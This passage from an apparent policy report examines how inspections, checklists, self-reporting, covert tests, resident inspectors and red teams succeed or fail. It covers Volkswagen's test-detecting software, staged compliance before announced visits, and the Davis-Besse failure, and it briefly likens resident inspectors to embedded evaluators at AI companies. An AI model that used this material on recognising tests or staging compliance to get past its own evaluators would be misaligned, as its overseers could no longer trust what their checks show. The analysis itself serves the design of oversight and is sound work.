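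The study may also understate the effect of inspections. The comparison workplaces knew they could be inspected too, and some probably kept their machine guards in place for that reason. Levine and colleagues measured what a visit adds when every workplace already faces possible inspection, so they could not measure what would happen if the agency closed.

### The surgical safety checklist

A surgical checklist is a cheaper check that the operating team carries out on itself. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item version that prompts staff to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the operation site. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals in different countries introduced it, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The British health service adopted the checklist nationally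 within weeks, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed during three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days of surgery or during the hospital stay went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. In children's surgery in Ontario, the complication rate was 4.08 per cent before the checklist and 4.12 per cent after it.

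The checklist may have reduced deaths even though the fall was not statistically significant. A fall of 0.06 percentage points across 106,370 operations would be about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes of each team's time. The data were consistent with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, but not with deaths falling by nearly half, as they had in the eight hospitals.

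One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked items on the checklist without carrying them out. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations, and almost all the large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 per cent. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether a team had completed the list. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, describes an editorial published with the study in which Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures. In one Dutch hospital, researchers found that staff fully completed the list in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory.

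In that Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77 per cent among patients whose checklist was complete and did not fall among the rest. Sicker patients may have had more incomplete checklists, because teams may skip items when a patient is bleeding or close to death. Urbach and colleagues thought this probably explained much of the difference. The original results also don't fit neatly with the idea that thorough use saves lives, because the eight hospitals achieved their gains without following every item, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*.

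Ontario's hospitals may also have lacked the training that made the checklist work elsewhere. Most of the other studies that found large gains had combined the checklist with extensive team training or a much broader set of safety checks. Ontario required no formal team training. Although 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had run a special intervention or educational programme, that could mean a half-hour talk or a month of rehearsals.

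The first study may have overstated the effect. Haynes and colleagues compared patients before and after the checklist without control hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were studying them, which often makes people work more carefully. Journals are also more likely to publish a hospital's improvement than its lack of one. Urbach and colleagues avoided that bias by including almost every hospital in the province, but they had no separate control group either. They thought other changes during the period were unlikely to have hidden a large benefit, since surgical results tend to improve over time.

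Low risk may help to explain why the average change in Ontario was small, since many patients were having minor procedures, including eye operations, and most went home the same day. It does not explain why patients who stayed in hospital gained so little. Their death rate was 1.71 per cent before the checklist, slightly higher than the rate in the eight hospitals, and fell only to 1.58 per cent. Administrative records miss some complications, as Urbach and colleagues concede, but they rarely miss a death.

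Clinicians who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and conclusions in a reply published by Longwoods, and feared that the study would harm patients by discouraging use of the checklist. They had an interest in the checklist's success, but also knew how hospitals had introduced it. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a follow-up article by Urbach's team, is subtitled "Overpromised or Underdelivered". Both are probably partly true. The first results were too good to expect everywhere, and reported compliance of nearly 100 per cent is hard to believe in busy operating rooms.

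Without observers, a checklist that doesn't work and one that teams don't use would produce the same figures. Urbach and colleagues could have resolved much of this uncertainty by sending observers to a random sample of operations to record whether the team actually stopped and went through the items. They could then have compared outcomes at hospitals that did so with outcomes at hospitals that only reported doing so.

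### When companies promise to police themselves

Ontario's ministry relied on hospitals to report on themselves, and many regulators rely on companies in the same way. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities did so more often when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

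Close monitoring helped, but explicit threats seemed to hurt. This may be because a company that makes a promise to escape a penalty has what it wanted once the regulator accepts the promise. A company that volunteers is more likely to believe in its promise, and regular inspections assure it that less careful competitors won't gain an advantage. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's own sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement.

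The facilities chose whether to commit, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of surveillance from the character of the companies. Still, its finding that poor compliers' promises are the least reliable is awkward for regulators who offer self-regulation to troubled companies as a way to reform. These companies are also the most likely to need to make such promises.

Companies' self-reporting to the US Environmental Protection Agency suggests another limit. The agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The violations they disclose tend to be minor compared with those the agency's own enforcement finds, and more often concern reporting than emissions. Companies may be missing the serious violations, or finding them and not disclosing them. In either case, an agency that judged companies by their disclosures would learn mostly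 about reporting violations. Researchers also disagree about whether recent inspections make companies more willing to disclose.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The Gujarat experiment is the clearest test because auditors under both systems measured the same pollutants, filled in the same form and sent it to the same regulator, and some of them worked for the same firms. Their reports became more truthful when the plants no longer chose and paid them and when they expected someone else to repeat the measurements. The California inspectors were also independent of the businesses they visited, which the agency chose at random. In Ontario, hospitals reported their own use of the checklist, and nobody routinely checked the reports.

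The successful checks also examined the danger directly. The Gujarat back-checkers sampled the smoke and wastewater, and the California inspectors went to the workplace. Ontario instead published the percentage of operations in which a team had used a checklist, which a hospital could raise to 100 without changing anything in the operating room.

An accurate audit report has little effect unless someone acts on it. The Gujarat plants that cleaned up were those that could expect severe penalties. Plants with smaller violations carried on much as before, even though their audits had become accurate.

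The evidence for the Gujarat package is stronger than the evidence for any of these conditions alone. The studies differ in country, industry and type of check, so the hospitals' disappointing results may be partly due to features of surgery unrelated to who reported the figures. The first checklist study, which covered eight hospitals, also reported on volunteers who were being observed. If being watched caused part of the improvement, the case for the checklist would be weaker, but the result would fit Short and Toffel's findings on surveillance.

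All of these researchers also studied harms that happen often enough to count, and disasters are much harder to study. Suppose a site has one chance in a thousand of a disaster each year and good inspection halves it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 sites in each group for a year. With 409 sites in each group, they would need about 115 years. They could measure everyday injuries instead, as Levine and colleagues did, but the Longford explosion happened at a company with a reassuring injury rate. For the rarest accidents, a regulator may have to judge a check by whether it finds faults that someone already knows are there.

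## Do unannounced inspections see more than announced ones?

The surprise visits by engineering colleges in Gujarat were only one part of a package, so we can't tell from them how much surprise adds by itself. Surprise should matter wherever people can fix things for a visit and let them slip afterwards. In studies that compared announced with unannounced inspections, the difference was large in some industries and almost zero in others.

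### The inspection game

In a simple game-theory model, a firm has enough reason to follow a safety rule when p × F ≥ c, where p is the yearly chance of an unannounced inspection, F is the fine if the inspector catches the firm breaking the rule, and c is the yearly cost of compliance. If compliance costs 100,000 a year and the fine is 1,000,000, a 10 per cent chance of a visit is enough, so an inspector who visits one firm a year, chosen at random, can deter ten firms from breaking the rule.

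Now suppose that the regulator gives notice, and that the firm can stage compliance for 5,000 by cleaning up, borrowing equipment and filling in missing records. Even if a visit is certain every year, the firm saves 95,000 by staging compliance instead of complying year-round. A larger fine makes no difference, because the firm never pays it. Staging would cost as much as complying only if the regulator came twenty times a year.

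Inspectors sometimes see through staging, though. If they do so one time in ten, an announced visit costs the cheating firm 5,000 plus an average of 100,000 in fines, and one certain visit a year again makes compliance cheaper. So announced inspections can still deter firms from breaking rules where compliance is hard to fake, such as those about a building's structure, but they should work badly for rules about keeping floors clean.

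Inspectors also respond to what firms do. If every firm complies, inspectors find nothing and the regulator is tempted to spend its money elsewhere, after which firms have no reason to comply. Suppose a visit costs the regulator 20,000 and catching a violation is worth 200,000 to it. Visits then cover their cost if firms break the rule at least 10 per cent of the time, and in the model's equilibrium firms break it at exactly that rate. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out in 1989 that doubling the fine in such a model halves the number of visits but doesn't change the rate of violations. A regulator can avoid this if it commits to a rate of visits and keeps it up even when it finds nothing, as California's safety agency did to some extent by choosing workplaces at random.

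### Food plants, nursing homes and hospitals

The clearest sign that notice changes what inspectors find comes from Finland. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) compared planned visits between 2016 and 2019 to meat, fish and dairy plants that had passed their previous inspection. Inspectors found faults that endangered food safety or misled consumers on 6.7 per cent of the 2,929 announced visits and 16.4 per cent of the 828 unannounced ones.

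The gap was widest for things a plant can fix quickly. Serious faults in the hygiene of storage areas were about nine times as common on unannounced visits, and faults in workers' hygiene about seven times. The ratio was about three for building maintenance and about two for the plant's own sampling and tests. Kosola and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of food-service premises by Nwako, in which one day's notice affected the grades but one hour's notice did not leave enough time to correct the faults.

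The Finnish inspectors chose which visits to announce, and they may have gone unannounced to plants they distrusted. Kosola and colleagues also could not test the comparison statistically, because it included the same plants repeatedly. But distrust alone would not easily explain why the gap was so much wider for storage hygiene than for building maintenance.

A randomised trial in Denmark, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), found no such gap. The researchers gave 23 public hospitals a date for a closing meeting with the surveyors and let them assume that the survey would take place just before it. At twelve hospitals, chosen at random, the surveyors came about three months early. They rated the hospitals on 113 indicators, and 96.0 per cent of the ratings were fully satisfactory at the surprised hospitals, compared with 96.5 per cent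 at the others. The researchers had expected surprise visits to raise the failure rate by about five percentage points, and the data rule out a difference that large.

However, the researchers had agreed with the hospitals that the results would stay private and would not affect accreditation, so the fine in the game was zero. Managers who knew the surveyors were coming had no formal reason to stage anything, and Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some may have done nothing to prepare. The trial shows that notice makes little difference when nothing is at stake, a much weaker conclusion than its title might suggest.

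Two comparisons in the Netherlands also found little difference. In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), inspectors visited Dutch nursing homes unannounced and then returned for an announced visit. The unannounced visits revealed no additional or different risks, but gave better insight into the quality of care. Announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organised. The study was exploratory, and knowing a home's risks from the first visit would have made them easier to spot on the second. In a study of 60 drug manufacturers, RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, found that announced and unannounced inspections produced the same findings, and suggested that the companies' very strict quality control probably explained this.

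These results fit the game fairly well. Notice should matter when a firm has faults to hide, can hide them quickly and would suffer if an inspector saw them. The Finnish plants probably met all three conditions, while the Danish trial removed the third and the Dutch drug companies may have had little to hide. But this explanation was fitted after the results were known, and no one seems to have tested it by varying both the stakes and the notice in one study.

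### What happens to patients while inspectors are in the building

Once an unannounced inspection starts, it is no longer a surprise. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them unannounced every 18 to 36 months, according to *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during the week of an inspection with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after it. Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the other weeks, a difference of about one death for every 550 patients.

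The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93 per cent in survey weeks and 6.41 per cent in other weeks. After adjustment the gap was 0.38 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.74. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual during a survey and kept them about as long, so they were not simply doing less.

Nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers found that the effect did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. They suggested that clinicians were more vigilant because somebody was watching. The study included no announced inspections, so it cannot show whether unannounced ones find more faults. It does suggest that even unannounced inspectors see somewhat better care than patients normally get, and that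 the improvement does not last.

In its reply, the Joint Commission urged hospitals to treat every week as survey week, Becker's Hospital Review reported. By the logic of the game, hospitals might not do so because a survey is unlikely in most weeks. Surveys come 18 to 36 months apart, so the chance of one in an average week is roughly between one in 80 and one in 160, and a hospital that has just had a survey can expect about a year and a half without another.

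### American inspectors in Indian and Chinese drug factories

An official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American drug factories without warning but could give foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, she said this made investigators abroad less likely to see how a plant ran from day to day.

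The FDA first tried to change this in India. From January 2014 to August 2015 it cut the notice for drug inspections there to one business day or less, according to GAO (2022). Its own staff in India and the State Department arranged visas and hotels, and the FDA afterwards stopped involving factories in travel arrangements anywhere. It then dropped the initiative, saying that it had no adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating the change and needed to analyse the data it had collected. *E&C Republicans Send Follow Up Letter to FDA*, from Republicans on a House committee, claims instead that the agency saw the programme as an obstacle to closer collaboration with India.

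The agency was also slow to collect evidence afterwards. Until June 2020 its database had no field to show whether an inspection was announced, and from July 2020 it announced all inspections because of the pandemic. Congress set aside $3.5 million for new pilots in India and China, and in January 2025 the agency was still evaluating the interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing (2025).

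In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories anyway. It gave no results from the pilots in the announcement, but said that inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms were warned in advance. This may be a good reason to inspect foreign factories more often, but it is weak evidence that notice was helping them hide faults, since inspectors were evidently finding many.

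The FDA did expand its use of unannounced inspections abroad. At its India office, the share of inspections that were unannounced rose from 47 per cent of 139 in the 2025 fiscal year to 87 per cent of the 76 carried out so far in the 2026 fiscal year. At its China office, the share rose from 19 to 61 per cent. EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*, a press release about a study of FDA inspections from 2014 to 2024, predicted that unannounced inspections would probably reveal even higher rates of non-compliance abroad. The study's lead author runs a company that sells regulatory intelligence.

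The first figures from India do not clearly support that prediction. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) gives the outcomes of drug factory inspections by calendar year. The share that ended in the most severe classification fell from 7 per cent (20 of 284) in 2024 to 5 per cent (11 of 212) in 2025, while the share that found any objectionable conditions rose from 44 to 49 per cent. Chance could easily account for both changes.

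Flat figures could mean that surprise made no difference, or that it worked so well that factories cleaned up permanently. An analyst quoted by Rediff offered another explanation, that the weaker factories had already dropped out. The FDA also chooses sites partly by risk, so the mix of factories inspected differs from year to year.

The FDA could separate these possibilities by choosing at random which inspections to announce. To detect a gap as large as the Finnish one, it would need about 170 inspections of each kind, roughly the number that its India and China offices carried out together in the 2025 fiscal year. It would also have to spread its inspectors evenly between the two groups, because the choice of inspector may matter at least as much as the notice. Among FDA staff who had made ten or more inspections in India or China over a decade, congressional investigators found that some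 reported problems nearly every time while others hardly ever did.

### Volkswagen and the test that a car could recognise

An unannounced inspection can still use a test that the company knows in advance. American regulators tested the exhaust of new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised these conditions from signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

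In the inspection game, this is staging that takes almost no effort. Once the software existed, it made the car appear compliant in every test, so the regulator could have tested ten times as many cars, on dates of its own choosing, and passed them all.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and real-world emissions by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to test diesel cars in the United States, expecting the results to show Europe how clean diesels could be. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them through California, and one as far as Seattle. Two were Volkswagens that had met the standard on laboratory rollers. The engineers reported in May 2014 that on the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20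 times. The third car, made by a different company, mostly stayed within the limit.

Even then it took 16 months to get an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. It also changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the usual driving pattern, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat the tests, after regulators refused to approve its next year's models without an explanation. About 480,000 cars in the United States and some 11 million worldwide had the software.

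Regulators had already seen this kind of cheating in 1998, when the makers of heavy truck engines settled a case over engines that ran cleaner in the official test than on the highway. The Environmental Protection Agency still tested cars mainly on laboratory rollers, and it had good reason to, because a fixed driving pattern makes results comparable between laboratories and fair between companies. After the Volkswagen scandal, the agency told manufacturers that it might also test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet. The European Union added a road test, but that test has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style that software could in principle detect.

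### Two hours' notice for nuclear inspectors

A regulator can inspect a food plant without its consent, but countries have to agree before foreigners may inspect their nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement from the early 1970s, a state gets a week's notice of most routine inspections, and at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. The agency may also make some routine inspections without notice.

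Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, raised a harder problem because the operators did not want inspectors to study their machines, while the inspectors needed to be sure that nobody had rearranged the machines to make uranium for bombs. In 1983 six countries with an interest in the technology agreed on a compromise with the IAEA and its European counterpart. Inspectors could ask to enter the centrifuge hall at unpredictable times, a limited number of times a year, and the operator had to let them in within two hours.

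Two hours' notice is long enough to cover a secret component with a sheet, but probably too short to reconnect the pipework and remove the traces. Inspectors can therefore give some notice, as long as it is shorter than the time staging takes. Similarly, an hour's warning did little to help the food-service premises in Nwako's study.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA staff regularly inspected the reactors Iraq had declared but did not go into the other buildings. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement introduced in 1997, gave the IAEA access to more places in the states that join it. The agency can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if its inspectors are already on the site. These states must also issue inspectors with visas valid for a year,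 because applying for a visa before each visit would give notice of it.

Delaying an inspection does not always hide the evidence. In early 2003 the IAEA asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused until August, and by then it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

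### What surprise costs and what it misses

Word of a surprise visit can get out. Until recently the FDA had to coordinate its inspections in India through local counterparts or health authorities, one of its officials said in News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers*. This gave more people the chance to warn a factory. When China's own drug regulator introduced surprise inspections, it adopted disciplinary measures for officials who leaked the plans, according to RAPS. At a large site, staff at the gate can also telephone the laboratory while the inspectors are signing in.

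Surprise visits waste more time than announced ones. The plant may be closed or the person with the records away, which is why the FDA still announces some of its American inspections. In the 2017 and 2018 fiscal years, about 40 per cent of the inspections assigned to its China office were for sites that turned out not to be subject to inspection. The agency cut that to under 10 per cent by phoning newly registered factories to ask whether they shipped drugs to the United States, but a call made shortly before an inspection could reveal that one is coming. Wasted trips also take up the time of a short-staffed agency, which had 51 vacancies for drug investigators in June 2024.

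Inspectors also see only what is there on the day. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) began a pilot of one-day assessments, and by the end of the month it had completed about 46, most of which required no action. It uses them for lower-risk sites, and investigators can stay longer if they find something serious. A pharmaceutical expert quoted in Express Pharma's *US FDA launches pilot for one-day inspectional assessments across facilities* (2026) warned that speed must not make inspections less thorough. An inspector might notice a dirty filling line in an afternoon, but not a flaw in an approved design, such as Boeing's MCAS. In China, FDA investigators have often relied on translators supplied by the factory they were inspecting, and arriving unannounced does not make the translation more accurate.

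Surprise may also damage cooperation, which matters most when the inspected party can refuse. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, after the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, and the IAEA lost its short-notice access to undeclared places there. Hospitals and nursing homes seem to mind much less. The Danish surveyors reported positive reactions from the hospitals they surprised, and Klerks and colleagues found evidence that unannounced visits reduced the burden on nursing homes, presumably because staff did not spend weeks preparing. The Dutch health inspectorate takes a middle course, described in *Publication of inspection frameworks*. It announces the theme of its unannounced visits for the coming months, such as hygiene in operating theatres, and publishes the criteria but not the dates. This prompts every hospital to improve its operating theatres,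 though a hospital may well neglect whatever is not on the list.

Surprise visits can become routine too. Finnish guidelines allow inspectors to halve the frequency of visits to a plant with an excellent record, but Kosola and colleagues found that longer gaps between visits were associated with somewhat worse grades. A minimum gap between inspections, such as the 18 months for American hospitals, leaves recently inspected sites with no risk of another visit during that time.

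A regulator could remove that safe period by drawing each week's sites at random from the full list, including the ones it visited last week, so that a site faces the same chance of a visit every week. But if the average gap were 27 months, the middle of the Joint Commission's range, about one site in nine would go more than five years without an inspection. Few regulators could defend that after an accident. The FDA treats an inspection as mandatory once a factory has gone five years without one. A regulator can combine a random draw with a maximum gap, but visits then become easier to predict as the deadline approaches.

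## What other designs keep reviewers testing and objecting?

When a surprise inspection finds nothing, the plant may be sound or the inspector may have missed a fault. A covert test removes that doubt because someone introduces a known fault or a fake case without warning and sees whether the checker catches it. At the warehouse, the owner could wedge the fire door open one night and read the log the next morning. A tester can also introduce rare faults at will, whereas back-checks like those in Gujarat reveal little about them because they repeat a measurement of whatever happens to be there.

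### A fake device and three ethics boards

In the United States, a clinical trial of a new drug or device cannot begin until an institutional review board, a committee of at least five people with varied backgrounds, has approved it. Some boards belong to universities, and others are independent companies. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how GAO investigators tested the independent boards. The investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery, a company whose only address was a mailbox, and a researcher with a forged medical licence. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices, and the investigators falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared it for sale.

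They sent the proposal to three boards. One, which ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies as Coast IRB of Colorado, asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read, then voted 7–0 to approve the trial. The board wrote in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe" and that the supposed clearance made a risk assessment unnecessary. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no clearance. The proposal also mentioned animal tests, but Coast never saw any results.

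Of the other two boards, one asked for the results of the animal tests and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The GAO team gave up because faking these would have taken medical knowledge. An employee of one board later called the proposal "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest he had ever seen at that board. But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence. Coast had asked for proof that the researcher was licensed, according to Medical Device Daily, and it accepted the forgery.

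A client would have found no warning in Coast's record. It advertised fast reviews and a "triple check" for quality, it had approved trials for major drug companies, and more than 70 research organisations had named it in their assurances to the government that they would protect their subjects. Counting its approvals and refusals would not have helped either. If one proposal in twenty is dangerous, a perfect board approves 95 per cent of proposals, but so does a board that refuses one in twenty at random. If a tester sends both boards a dangerous proposal, the perfect board will refuse it and the random one will approve it 19 times out of 20.

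The GAO team also set up a fake review board and registered it with the US health department. The department approved the fake device company's assurance, which named the fake board as the company's overseer. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and assurances a month, and officials said the department did not check whether the information was true. They also said that evaluating the boards more closely would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because anyone lying would probably be caught when applying for federal money. But one of the boards that rejected the device told the GAO that the assurance number had made the company look credible. A real company also sent the fake board its plans for a trial involving invasive surgery.

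Coast complained that the GAO had used fraud to deceive it. Boards do have to trust applicants to some extent, but the two that refused had received the same false papers. The FDA found that Coast had broken regulations, and Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies. By the end of April 2009 Coast was closing down (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*).

The test was much better evidence about Coast than about review boards in general. One failure among three boards is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent, and the GAO had picked boards that asked for less paperwork at the start.

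### Fake bombs at airports

American airport checkpoints have faced covert tests far more often. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security sent undercover staff through them, and screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. The official results are secret, so this figure comes from officials who had heard them. In one test a man set off the metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Roth (2015), the inspector general, gave Congress no numbers but said that the results were consistent at every airport and that his team had found "layers of security simply missing". Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reported that, after a later round, a source told ABC that a failure rate of 80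 per cent was "in the ballpark" and that the testers had been secretaries and administrative workers.

These rates depend on what the testers hide and how well they hide it, so they don't measure the share of real weapons that screeners miss. Screeners could also pass every test by searching everyone thoroughly, so a fair test also needs some harmless cases, or at least a record of how many ordinary passengers the screeners stop.

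The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also tests itself, and its local tests had become easy to recognise. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), auditors watched 22 tests of screeners, some run by airport staff and others by visiting teams from headquarters. Screeners caught the item in every local test the auditors saw, but failed many of the headquarters tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as he normally did. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag.

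National figures showed the same pattern. In each of three six-month periods from late 2016, local teams reported higher detection rates at checkpoints than headquarters teams did for the same kinds of test, and the gap was wider than the TSA's own limit. The TSA had been reporting the local rates to the White House budget office every quarter. The agency already had reason to distrust them, because a contractor had found the same problem with an earlier testing programme in 2015.

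Another TSA office kept its tests secret more successfully. It told an airport's security director only just before testing began, ran tests at several checkpoints at once and left after one round, because word spreads quickly. But from 2015 it submitted nine weaknesses to the agency's process for fixing them, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none. In some cases the agency took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

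### Inspectors who never leave

Companies can't easily stage compliance for an inspector who is there every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. They can move around the site as freely as the plant's own employees, and specialists from regional offices and headquarters supplement their work. Embedded evaluators at AI companies, which a later section covers, work on a similar principle. Because every plant has resident inspectors, there is no comparison group to show how many accidents they prevent, and the best-known case of resident inspection is a failure.

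In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. They found it by chance while repairing a cracked tube, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Tubes through the lid had cracked, and boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

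Unlike the nursing-home inspectors who ticked standards without reading them, these inspectors had seen physical signs of the danger. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that they knew about boric acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the acid, and that a resident inspector had seen a picture of rust and acid on the lid during refuelling in 2000. But they did not know what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have known.

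Others had made it easy to regard the deposits as harmless. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* explains that in 1993 the industry concluded that somebody would notice a leaking tube before the acid did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. According to the working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), the plant treated acid on the lid as "routine", and one report about it stayed open for about two years. The NRC also rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer throughout the years when the corrosion was probably spreading, which meant fewer inspections and fewer questions.

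An inspector's presence can therefore become routine. An inspector who sees the same deposits at every shutdown may grow used to them, as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings. The inspector is also likely to hear the company's explanation first. An agency can move inspectors between plants, but newcomers take time to learn what is normal. The NRC's response included training its inspectors about boric acid. The GAO thought that this kind of corrosion was unlikely to recur soon, but that the NRC was still poorly placed to notice other early signs of trouble.

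Better reports might not have been enough either. NRC officials told the GAO that the agency would have acted on the signs only if it had considered them a significant safety concern. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked Davis-Besse to inspect its tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised on mid-February, even though it estimated the risk to be above the level it generally accepted.

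### Dissent by appointment

An inspector can object to something visible, but a board often has to judge a plan that nobody has carried out yet. Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, as the Catholic Church did for candidates for sainthood from 1587 until 1983. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks the technique usually fails, and describes her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

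In the first experiment, each participant sat with three others, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. Everybody favoured a low award. The messages that seemed to come from the other three were written in advance. Some participants met no disagreement, while others met a person who argued for a high award and either seemed sincere or had been asked by the experimenter to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards, participants who thought the dissenter was sincere listed more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right.

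In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that it did not help if the devil's advocate really believed the assigned position and everyone knew it. After eight rounds on a management problem, only participants who faced an apparently sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot hope to change the mind of someone playing a part.

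The "authentic" dissenter was also following a script, so these experiments show the effect of what listeners believed about the dissenter. They measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether a group dropped a bad plan. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared devil's advocacy with real differences of opinion in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in three-person groups. Real differences did more to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preferred choice. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* that disagreement before a discussion helped groups whose members each held only part of the information the group needed.

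A devil's advocate may still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to one made better judgements than people who were not. The amount of work put into the objection probably matters too. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth described an investment firm that, after choosing a stock, spends several days writing a case against buying it, which colleagues then question. She thought this came close to real dissent, though she was describing one firm's habit and not an experiment.

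A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or system. Nemeth regards it as a stronger version of the devil's advocate that often still lacks sincerity. Her findings seem to apply best to red teams that only argue. A board may discount a red team's argument that a checkpoint is weak because the team was paid to make it, but if the team walks through the checkpoint with a fake bomb, its sincerity doesn't matter. An organisation that wants a red team to influence decisions should therefore let it demonstrate faults where possible. For matters that only argument can settle, the organisation should look for people who already disagree.

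Red teams can become a ritual if managers limit what the teams may attack, give them only two days, or bring them in after the decision. The organisation can then truthfully say that a red team reviewed the plan. A sincere dissenter is harder to control than a red team, but managers can more easily leave that person out of the next meeting.

### Getting bad news past the boss

Sincere dissenters often work inside the organisation, like the Boeing employees who asked about MCAS. A protected reporting channel lets them take a concern to someone outside their chain of command without being punished. American pilots have had one since 1976. They send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before passing the information on, and the FAA generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations they report promptly.

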